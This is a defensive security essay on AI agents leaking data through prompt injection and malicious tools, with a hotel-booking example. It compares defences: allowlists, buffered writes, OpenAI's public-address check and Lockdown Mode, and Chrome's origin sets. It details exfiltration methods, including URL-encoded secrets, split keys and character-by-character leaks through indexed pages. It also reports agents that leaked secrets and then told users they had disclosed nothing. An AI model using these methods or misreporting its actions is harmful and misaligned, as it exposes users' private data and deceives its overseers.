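*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a firm would miss if it looked for hidden recipients by reading what the agent reports at the end. The researchers built a small assistant at eBay that fetched a preview of any web page the user mentioned. The user always asked it to summarise the page. The assistant's context also held a made-up secret key, and the page contained an instruction to send the key to a server the researchers controlled.

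They varied where on the page the instruction appeared, whether the assistant reached the page directly or through redirects, and whether it had to send the key whole or in four pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, and the server received a request in 423 of the 480 runs (88%). In 95% of the successful attacks, the assistant's final answer was harmless, so checking that answer would not have revealed the attack. In 120 further runs with ordinary pages, the server received no requests.

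Splitting the key made the attack less reliable. About 77% of split-key runs reached the server, compared with 99% when the assistant sent the key whole. Splitting also made single requests harder to recognise. The first request revealed sensitive text in 96.7% of whole-key runs and 26.3% of split-key runs. The paper gives a lower figure, 15.8%, for the first three requests of the split-key runs. This is impossible under its own definition, because the first three requests include the first, so the exact size of the drop is doubtful.

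Lan and colleagues then tried several defences on the simplest version of the attack, again with 30 runs each.

| Defence | Runs in which the model tried to send the key | Runs that leaked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Warning in the model's instructions | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Tags marking outside text as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Warning and tags | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Domain allowlist | 100% | 0% |
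| Check for suspicious addresses | 83.3% | 0% |
| Filter for words such as "password" | 23.3% | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking text | 0% | 0% |

The model tried every time, and the allowlist blocked every attempt. This was bound to happen because the researchers chose an attacker's domain that was plainly not on the list. The paper also tested a check for suspicious addresses, which it calls redirect detection, although the test involved no redirects. An attacker with an ordinary-looking address might have passed this check, which looked for features such as unusual domain endings and telltale words.

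The last two rows are hard to interpret because a filter that acts after the model has written a request should not change how often the model tries. The paper suggests that the model avoided random-looking text when the filter was on, but does not explain how the model would have known about the filter.

The high success rate probably overstates the risk for a well-built product, because the test used one small model with minimal instructions and placed the secret directly in its context. The finding about final answers should apply more readily to such a product, because an agent's reply need not mention what its tools did. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) recounts a case disclosed by OpenAI that involved no attacker. An agent retrieved the right data locally, then uploaded it to a public text-sharing site to get a web address that its browser tool could cite.

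Lan's team recommend judging an agent by its network traffic. For web requests, that traffic shows which server received the data. With postmark-mcp, it would have shown only Postmark as the destination, because the second recipient was listed in a field inside the message.

### Tools that misstate what they do

The tool's author writes each operation's declaration, and Agent libOS runs its flow check only on operations that declare egress. A tool that falsely declares that it sends nothing therefore avoids the check. To address this, Zhang requires the host to accept each tool's contract before use, but the firm still has to find out whether the contract is true.

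Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, measured how often tools match their descriptions. They collected 19,200 tools from 2,214 MCP connectors and had a language model compare each description with the code. The model judged 1,907 tools (9.93%) inconsistent, and 35% of the connectors had at least one inconsistent tool. Another 2,170 tools had no description.

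About three quarters of the inconsistencies concerned what the tool was for, and many of these tools lacked features listed in their descriptions. The other quarter, roughly 470 tools, had side effects that the description left out, such as changing files, using a lot of computing power or sending data elsewhere. One tool was described as converting a "local PDF file" to text, but it uploaded the file to an outside service. An assistant that chose it to keep a contract on the firm's own computer would have sent the contract to that service.

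The true numbers may be lower. In a test on 400 real tools, the model wrongly flagged 8 of the 203 consistent ones, or about 4%. Most of the 17,030 tools with descriptions were consistent, so a 4% error rate would produce several hundred false alarms. If the test's error rates held for the whole collection, about 1,300 of the 1,907 would be real, which is still about one in thirteen of the tools with descriptions.

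These descriptions were also written for a language model to read, and most were not meant as security declarations. Agent skills, folders of instructions and scripts that users add to an agent, have the same gap. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) points out that the standard format lets an author list tools the skill may use without asking, but doesn't require a list of everything the skill can do.

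Three measures can make a false declaration less dangerous: pinning each tool to a specific version, comparing its declaration with what it does, and having something other than the tool do the final sending.

### Pinning a tool's version

A firm that pins a tool installs one exact version and stays on it until somebody approves another. Anyone who had pinned postmark-mcp at 1.0.15 would have avoided the blind copy. The pin has to cover the tool's code, because the line that added the blind copy in 1.0.16 was inside the program, and a fingerprint of only the tool's name, description and inputs could have stayed the same.

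Pinning does not help a firm that first installs the tool after the malicious change. Koi reported this package eight days after that change, so a firm that waited two weeks before installing any new release would have avoided it. But the delay works only if other people examine the release in the meantime, and it holds back urgent security fixes. Pinning also has no effect on a connector that runs on its supplier's servers, because the supplier can change the code without the firm installing anything.

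Checking who published the package would have been more direct. Postmark now offers an official package under its parent company's name, ActiveCampaign. It relies on only a few outside packages, each pinned to an exact version. A firm could allow only connectors from publishers it has confirmed. *Auditable Agents* (2026) suggests scanning for missing signatures and version pins before an agent is deployed, using an email-sending skill as its example. It acknowledges that the scan cannot guarantee how the skill will behave when it runs.

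### Comparing declarations with what tools do

A firm can also monitor the tool as it runs. AgentSpy runs an agent inside a small virtual machine and records every program it starts, every file it opens and every host it contacts, including those of any helper scripts. An agent's own log might show only that it ran a script, while AgentSpy's record would show the script opening a private key and connecting to an unknown server. Using a fixed set of rules, AgentSpy detected four of the five kinds of attack that Bühler and colleagues tested and raised no false alarms in 50 runs.

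Such a comparison needs a statement of what the tool is supposed to contact. In *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, Li et al. (2026) describe a demonstration by the security company Mitiga, which published a skill that posed as a testing aid. Once a developer installed and activated it, the skill sent the project's entire code to an outside server, and the audit log stayed empty. They argue that even a log of every action would not have been enough, because the agent was doing what the skill asked. A reviewer would also need to know which files and hosts the skill should use.

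*SkillSentry* (2026) infers the missing statement from the skill's advertised purpose. It runs the skill in a decoy environment before anyone installs it and looks for effects that the purpose does not explain. On a measure that combines missed attacks with false alarms, it scored 96.3% on a standard test and 86.3% when the researchers had added harmful behaviour to a harmless skill. The lower score is more relevant to postmark-mcp, which started as a copy of honest code. A firm would also have to repeat the test for every new version, since the first 15 versions of postmark-mcp would have passed.

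For an email tool, the firm needs a record of addresses as well as hosts. The delivery service keeps one in its log, which is where Koi and Postmark both told users to look for the copies. An ordinary program could automatically compare the recipients in each tool call with those in the log and disable the connector as soon as they differ. One message would still leak before the program caught the problem, but the firm can make sure that message is harmless by sending a test email through every new version before it handles real mail.

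A malicious tool could send no hidden copies during the test and start later, or copy only some messages. The continuing comparison with the log would still catch it, provided the log comes directly from the delivery service. If the firm reads the log through the same connector, the connector can leave out the extra recipient.

### Holding writes until the agent has finished

GitHub Agentic Workflows runs AI agents on jobs such as fixing documentation and writing tests. GitHub's *Under the hood* explains that the agent can read a project but can only propose changes to it. A component called SafeOutputs stores the proposals until the agent has stopped. It then discards proposals of any type that the workflow's author has not allowed, enforces limits such as three pull requests per run, and removes secrets and unwanted web addresses.

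A second AI agent, with no permission to change anything, looks for leaked secrets and malicious code. If it finds a threat, the workflow stops. According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, separate jobs make the approved changes, and each has only the permissions it needs. An agent that has followed a planted instruction therefore can't publish anything itself, and a program or a person can inspect every change before it is made.

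The same arrangement would suit the office manager's assistant. It could prepare ten emails, and a trusted program could show her every recipient of each one before sending them. The connector, postmark-mcp, has to do its work before this review. If the buffer held the assistant's requests for review and then passed them to the connector, she would see only one recipient for each request, and the connector would add the other afterwards. A program the firm trusts has to send exactly the message that passed the review. The connector must also never hold the firm's Postmark credential, or it could send mail without waiting for the review.

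In GitHub's design, fetching a web page is a read, so it happens while the agent is running, and a firewall with a domain allowlist limits where those requests can go. GitHub says the buffered stage does not protect against failures of the underlying isolation or against credentials with the wrong permissions. The reviewing agent is a language model and can make mistakes. By default it uses the same AI service as the first agent, so it normally adds no new model provider to the list of recipients.

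Buffering works best when the agent can finish its job without seeing the results of its actions. A workflow that proposes a documentation fix overnight loses little by waiting. An assistant arranging a meeting has to send a question, read the answer and send another, so the manager would again have to approve emails one at a time, though she would see everyone who would receive them.

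## ChatGPT and Chrome: destinations no list can name in advance

GitHub's agents can use a fixed list of websites because fixing documentation takes only a few known sources. Suppose the office manager asks her assistant to compare hotels in Leeds for two nights and book the best value. The assistant may need a dozen hotel sites, a map and some reviews, and nobody at the firm could have listed them all in advance. Companies sell agents for this kind of job. Bloomberg Law's *Google Chrome's AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026) reports that Google launched auto browse, an agent that opens sites and clicks around in Chrome to do tasks such as comparing prices on airline and hotel sites.

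### What a page request tells the site

ForcedLeak and EchoLeak both carried stolen data out in the address of an image. The address of an ordinary page can also carry stolen data, because the site's server receives the full address before returning anything, and many servers log it. An agent can therefore leak data just by opening a page, without filling in a form or sending a message.

Users often would not mind a link that shares some of their information. OpenAI's *ChatGPT generated links* gives the example of someone who asks where to buy a car nearby. ChatGPT may use the person's home city to offer a link with "London" in its path, and clicking the link reveals that city to the car site. But a planted instruction could make the model put the subject line of a private email in the path instead.

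Removing untrusted images and links from replies, as Salesforce did, does not control which pages an agent opens itself. Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool* describes an attack on Google's Gemini that worked despite earlier restrictions on images and links. A planted prompt made Gemini's browsing tool request a page whose address contained the user's saved information and location.

### Where a fixed list is practical

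Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, argue that domain allowlists are impractical for general search and retrieval tools, which are valuable because they reach many sources. With a list of 50 travel sites, the assistant would miss most small hotels, and the manager might never notice. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) adds that strict lists cause frequent warnings, and people learn to click through them.

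This argument applies to general tools, and Zhang and Pei still recommend lists of vetted hosts as a defence, with limits on how much each tool may send. A narrower agent loses much less when its destinations are restricted. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, built a concert-ticket assistant to test attacks. They recommend that the model choose only an event and that the application build the address. OpenAI offers a domain allowlist for Codex, its coding agent, which may need the web only to look up documentation, but nobody has a comparable list of every hotel the manager might want.

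### OpenAI's check on the exact address

In January 2026, OpenAI described a check that lets ChatGPT open an address automatically if that exact address was already public, independently of any user's conversation. The check does not depend on whether the site is trustworthy. OpenAI looks for the address in an index built by a crawler, a program that explores the web and records the addresses it finds, as a search engine does. The crawler has no access to conversations or accounts. If the address is not in the index, the system either has the agent try another site or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation.

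An address that was public before the manager typed anything is unlikely to contain her payroll figures. In the flow rule's terms, the check gives the address a sensitivity of 0, so it can go to any sink, however low the ceiling, and nobody has to rate the hotels. The check also deals with forwarding services like the one in EchoLeak. An address that made Microsoft Teams fetch an attacker's page, with stolen data attached, would have been missing from the index even though Teams itself was well known.

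OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) calls the mechanism Safe Url. It applies to page visits in Atlas, OpenAI's browser, and to searches and page visits in Deep Research, a feature that compiles reports from many sources. When the system asks the user to confirm a request, it shows the information that the request would transmit, which is easier to judge than a bare address.

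The check will interrupt some harmless work. Hotel sites often put the dates and number of guests in the address of a results page, and a crawler is unlikely to have recorded the manager's exact combination. Some site owners ask OpenAI not to catalogue their sites, and ChatGPT then asks the user to confirm every link to those sites. Neither of OpenAI's two posts gives a figure for how often users see these prompts.

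### Leaking data through known addresses

Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* describes how the check developed. In early 2023, Rehberger told OpenAI that data could leak through web addresses. OpenAI added a first check that December, but Rehberger later found ways around it and apps that lacked it. OpenAI strengthened the check around August 2025.

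Another bypass, ZombieAgent, was public by early January 2026. According to *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, the security company Radware got ChatGPT to leak data one character at a time by having it open addresses that differed only in their last letter or digit. OpenAI responded by stopping ChatGPT from opening links found in emails, with exceptions including addresses in a well-known public index.

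An index makes this attack harder but does not rule it out. Rehberger notes that a large website probably already has 36 indexed pages, enough to assign one to each letter and digit. Every address is public, but the order in which the agent visits them spells out the secret. Each choice among 36 pages reveals up to log₂ 36, or about 5.2 bits, which is one character. With 10,000 pages, each choice reveals up to 13.3 bits, enough for four digits. According to Rehberger, OpenAI's technical paper acknowledges this leak. Rehberger suggests that the agent should never request the same page twice in a session. That would hamper the attack, though a larger site could assign several pages to each character.

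The check also works only where OpenAI's developers have applied it. In 2026, Check Point Research found that a single malicious prompt could open a hidden outbound channel from the environment where ChatGPT runs code. Data sent that way bypassed the check on links.

### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI also offers a stricter setting called Lockdown Mode. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it in February for Enterprise, education and healthcare plans, and an update in June extended it to personal accounts and smaller businesses. When it is on, ChatGPT reads only saved copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live request outside OpenAI's network. The setting also turns off Deep Research, file downloads and the agent mode that acts on websites.

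This stops the leak through known addresses. If the assistant reads a saved copy of a hotel's page, it sends no request to the hotel's server, so the hotel cannot learn which page the assistant chose. But the room rates may be out of date, and the assistant cannot make the booking.

Lockdown Mode uses fixed rules to allow or block operations by type. Connected apps are an exception in company-managed workspaces, where an administrator chooses the apps and the actions each may take. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the help page for the setting, advises administrators to let an app write only where they are confident that an attacker cannot see the result. An administrator following this advice might allow posts to a channel that only colleagues read, but would not allow comments on a public page. Making these choices requires the same knowledge of recipients as building a sink registry.

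Apps that an administrator has allowed can still leak data, and a planted instruction in a saved page can still distort an answer. Lockdown Mode does not affect network access in Codex, and people with personal accounts can turn the mode off for a single chat. A manager who needs today's room rates will be tempted to do that, and her assistant would then visit unfamiliar sites without its protection.

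Willison (2026) praised the setting in June because it does not rely on a model that an attacker could deceive. He also inferred that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined attacker. The leak through known addresses supports that inference, since only Lockdown Mode removes the leak.

### Chrome's origin sets

Browsers already have a same-origin policy, which stops a script on one site from reading a page on another. An origin is a protocol (such as http or https), a host name and a port number, which identifies a service on the host. An agent can get around this policy by reading a page on one site and typing what it learned into another. In *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested five browsers with built-in agents and found such transfers both with and without an attacker.

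*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Google's design, which keeps two sets of origins for each session. The agent may only read pages from the first set, but it may also click and type on pages from the second. If a page includes a frame from an origin outside both sets, such as an advertisement, the browser does not show that frame to the model.

The planning model can propose a new site, but a separate gating function decides whether the site is relevant to the user's task. This function receives no untrusted web content. Tests by Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian show why this isolation matters. They wrote an allowlist into their ticket assistant's instructions, then planted a concert review claiming that the list now included an internal address. Six of the seven models ignored the claim in all ten trials. The seventh, Llama 3.3, fetched the address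 in all ten, compared with six out of ten when its instructions contained no list.

Opening a page sends a request even if the agent is only allowed to read the site. Chrome therefore limits the addresses the model writes to known public ones, much as OpenAI does. Chrome also asks the user before the agent visits certain banking or medical sites or signs in with a saved password. It tries to pause before the agent buys something or sends a message, so the user can approve the step or complete it themselves. A work log shows what the agent has done.

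The two sets limit the agent only coarsely. R is the set of sites the agent may read, and W is the set where it may also act. Anything the agent reads in R can end up at any site in W. If the manager asks the agent to find her travel dates in her webmail and then book a hotel, R includes the webmail and W includes the hotel. The sets would stop a planted instruction from making the agent send her mail to an unrelated site, but not from making it type her mail into the hotel's booking form.

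Google started with a simpler version that tracked only W. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested agents in seven browsers in January and February 2026 for *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*. In Atlas, they got the agent to summarise a page that contained a frame from another site and enter the summary in a form, which then submitted itself to the attacker. Chrome with Gemini also met the preconditions for this attack, so a successful prompt injection could have had the same result. OpenAI's link check would not necessarily catch such a theft, because a form can send its contents in the body of a request and leave the address unchanged. Google acknowledged the report, but OpenAI declined it because it lacked an end-to-end prompt injection attack.

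It is unclear whether Chrome now enforces both sets. In August, Berschadski (2026) said in *Future Mode Part 2* that Chrome limits the agent to sites relevant to its task, but did not mention a separate read-only set. Later that month, Dsilva (2026), a product director for Chrome, announced that paying US subscribers could use auto browse on Android phones.

A finer rule would track which data goes to which site. Wang and colleagues built one, SOPGuard, into an open-source browser. It labels data with its origin and carries the labels into whatever the agent writes. Before the agent enters data from one origin on another, the browser asks the user. SOPGuard reduced violations to zero in the researchers' tests and added 2% to 6% to the running time. It would ask the manager before the agent entered her mail in the hotel's form, and also before it entered her travel dates, since they came from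 the same mailbox.

### Comparing hotels and booking one

The table follows the manager's request through each design. The Chrome column assumes that the browser enforces both sets.

| Step | OpenAI's link check | Lockdown Mode | Chrome's origin sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a hotel's public home page | Admits if the address is in the index | Shows a saved copy, if available | Admits if the site is relevant |
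| Open a new address that contains her dates | Asks, or tells the agent to try another way | Refuses | Refuses |
| Type her dates into the hotel's search form | Asks if the dates would appear in a new address | Refuses | Admits if the agent may act on the site |
| Open a stranger's address containing payroll data | Asks, or tells the agent to try another way | Refuses | Refuses |
| Pay for the room | Checks only what appears in an address | Refuses | Asks |

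Chrome treats the same dates differently in the second and third rows. Typing them into a form on an approved site is an ordinary part of the task, but a new address written by the model could contain any hidden data. This lets the assistant work without prompting the user often, but it relies on the gating function having approved the right hotel's site.

The link check treats the harmless dates and the stolen payroll data the same way, because it determines only whether an address is new. The manager has to tell them apart by reading the text in the prompt. She could easily spot a salary figure in plain words, but probably not one the attacker had encoded.

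### Choices that reveal private facts

An agent can also give away a secret by choosing an option on a page. *AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ordinary pages with no planted instructions. In one task, the agent looked up the user's role in a trade union and then registered the user for a community event on another site. The user had told it not to reveal personal details to any website. The event site let people register through one of several organisations or without naming any. Agents that had read the union record chose the union option in 90.3% of sessions.

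Across 9,760 sessions with six models, agents that held a secret revealed it through their choices 61.1% of the time. Some of those choices would have matched the secret by chance. In the occupation test, an agent picking at random from three occupations and a general option would match the user's occupation a quarter of the time. But the models' notes suggest that they did not recognise the problem. In 18.1% of sessions, the agent had noted that it must not share the information, and in more than half of those it revealed the information anyway. In about a third of the sessions with a leak, the agent told the user that it had disclosed nothing.

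A hotel might offer a special rate for relatives of patients at a nearby hospital. If the assistant has seen a hospital letter in the manager's mail, it might select that rate without asking her. The link check would allow this if the rate page's address was public, and Chrome would allow it because the hotel is relevant to the task. Chrome's pause before payment might let the manager notice, but by then the site would have recorded the choice.

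Shahriar and colleagues define the leak in terms of probabilities. Let S be the private fact and O the choice that the site observes. With the page, the task and everything else the site knows held fixed, a leak is possible if, for some values s and s′ and some choice o,

Pr(O = o | S = s) ≠ Pr(O = o | S = s′).

An agent that has never read the hospital letter can't be influenced by it when choosing a rate. The firm can therefore prevent this leak by having one agent find the travel dates and a second agent, which receives only those dates, book the room. The manager might lose a discount, but she can still ask for it herself.

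### Registries built during the task

Chrome's sets resemble a registry that the browser builds as the agent works. Something other than the planning model decides what goes on the list. Each entry identifies a site and what the agent may do there, and the browser enforces those limits. An entry lasts for only one session, so it is unlikely to outlive its domain's registration, as Salesforce's entry did.

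But the entries in Chrome's sets have no trust level or sensitivity ceiling. The gating function admits sites for their relevance, so it could admit a fraudulent hotel site during a hotel search. The agent can send anything it has read to any site where it may act, so each of those sites in effect has the highest ceiling. Chrome's sets are therefore better described as task-specific allowlists, and the pauses for confirmation do some of what a ceiling would do.

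Like a registry, OpenAI's index is a long list of addresses that the model cannot edit, but it does not show who runs a site, and it can include an attacker's own pages. The link check labels the address as public, so it does not need to judge the recipient. The label covers the text of the address but not the agent's reason for choosing it, so the choice can still leak a secret, much as skipped steps did in CaMeL's interpreter.

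The office manager's firm could use both kinds of control. Her assistant could compare hotels using only addresses that were already public. When she picked one, the runtime could register that hotel's site with a ceiling of 1, enough for a guest's name and dates, and remove the entry after the booking. She would then have only one site to check, instead of a dozen, to make sure it belonged to the hotel. If the hotel's page contained an instruction to send the draft budget, the runtime would block it, because the budget's label of 2 is above the site's ceiling. She could enter the card details herself, so the assistant would not need to read them.
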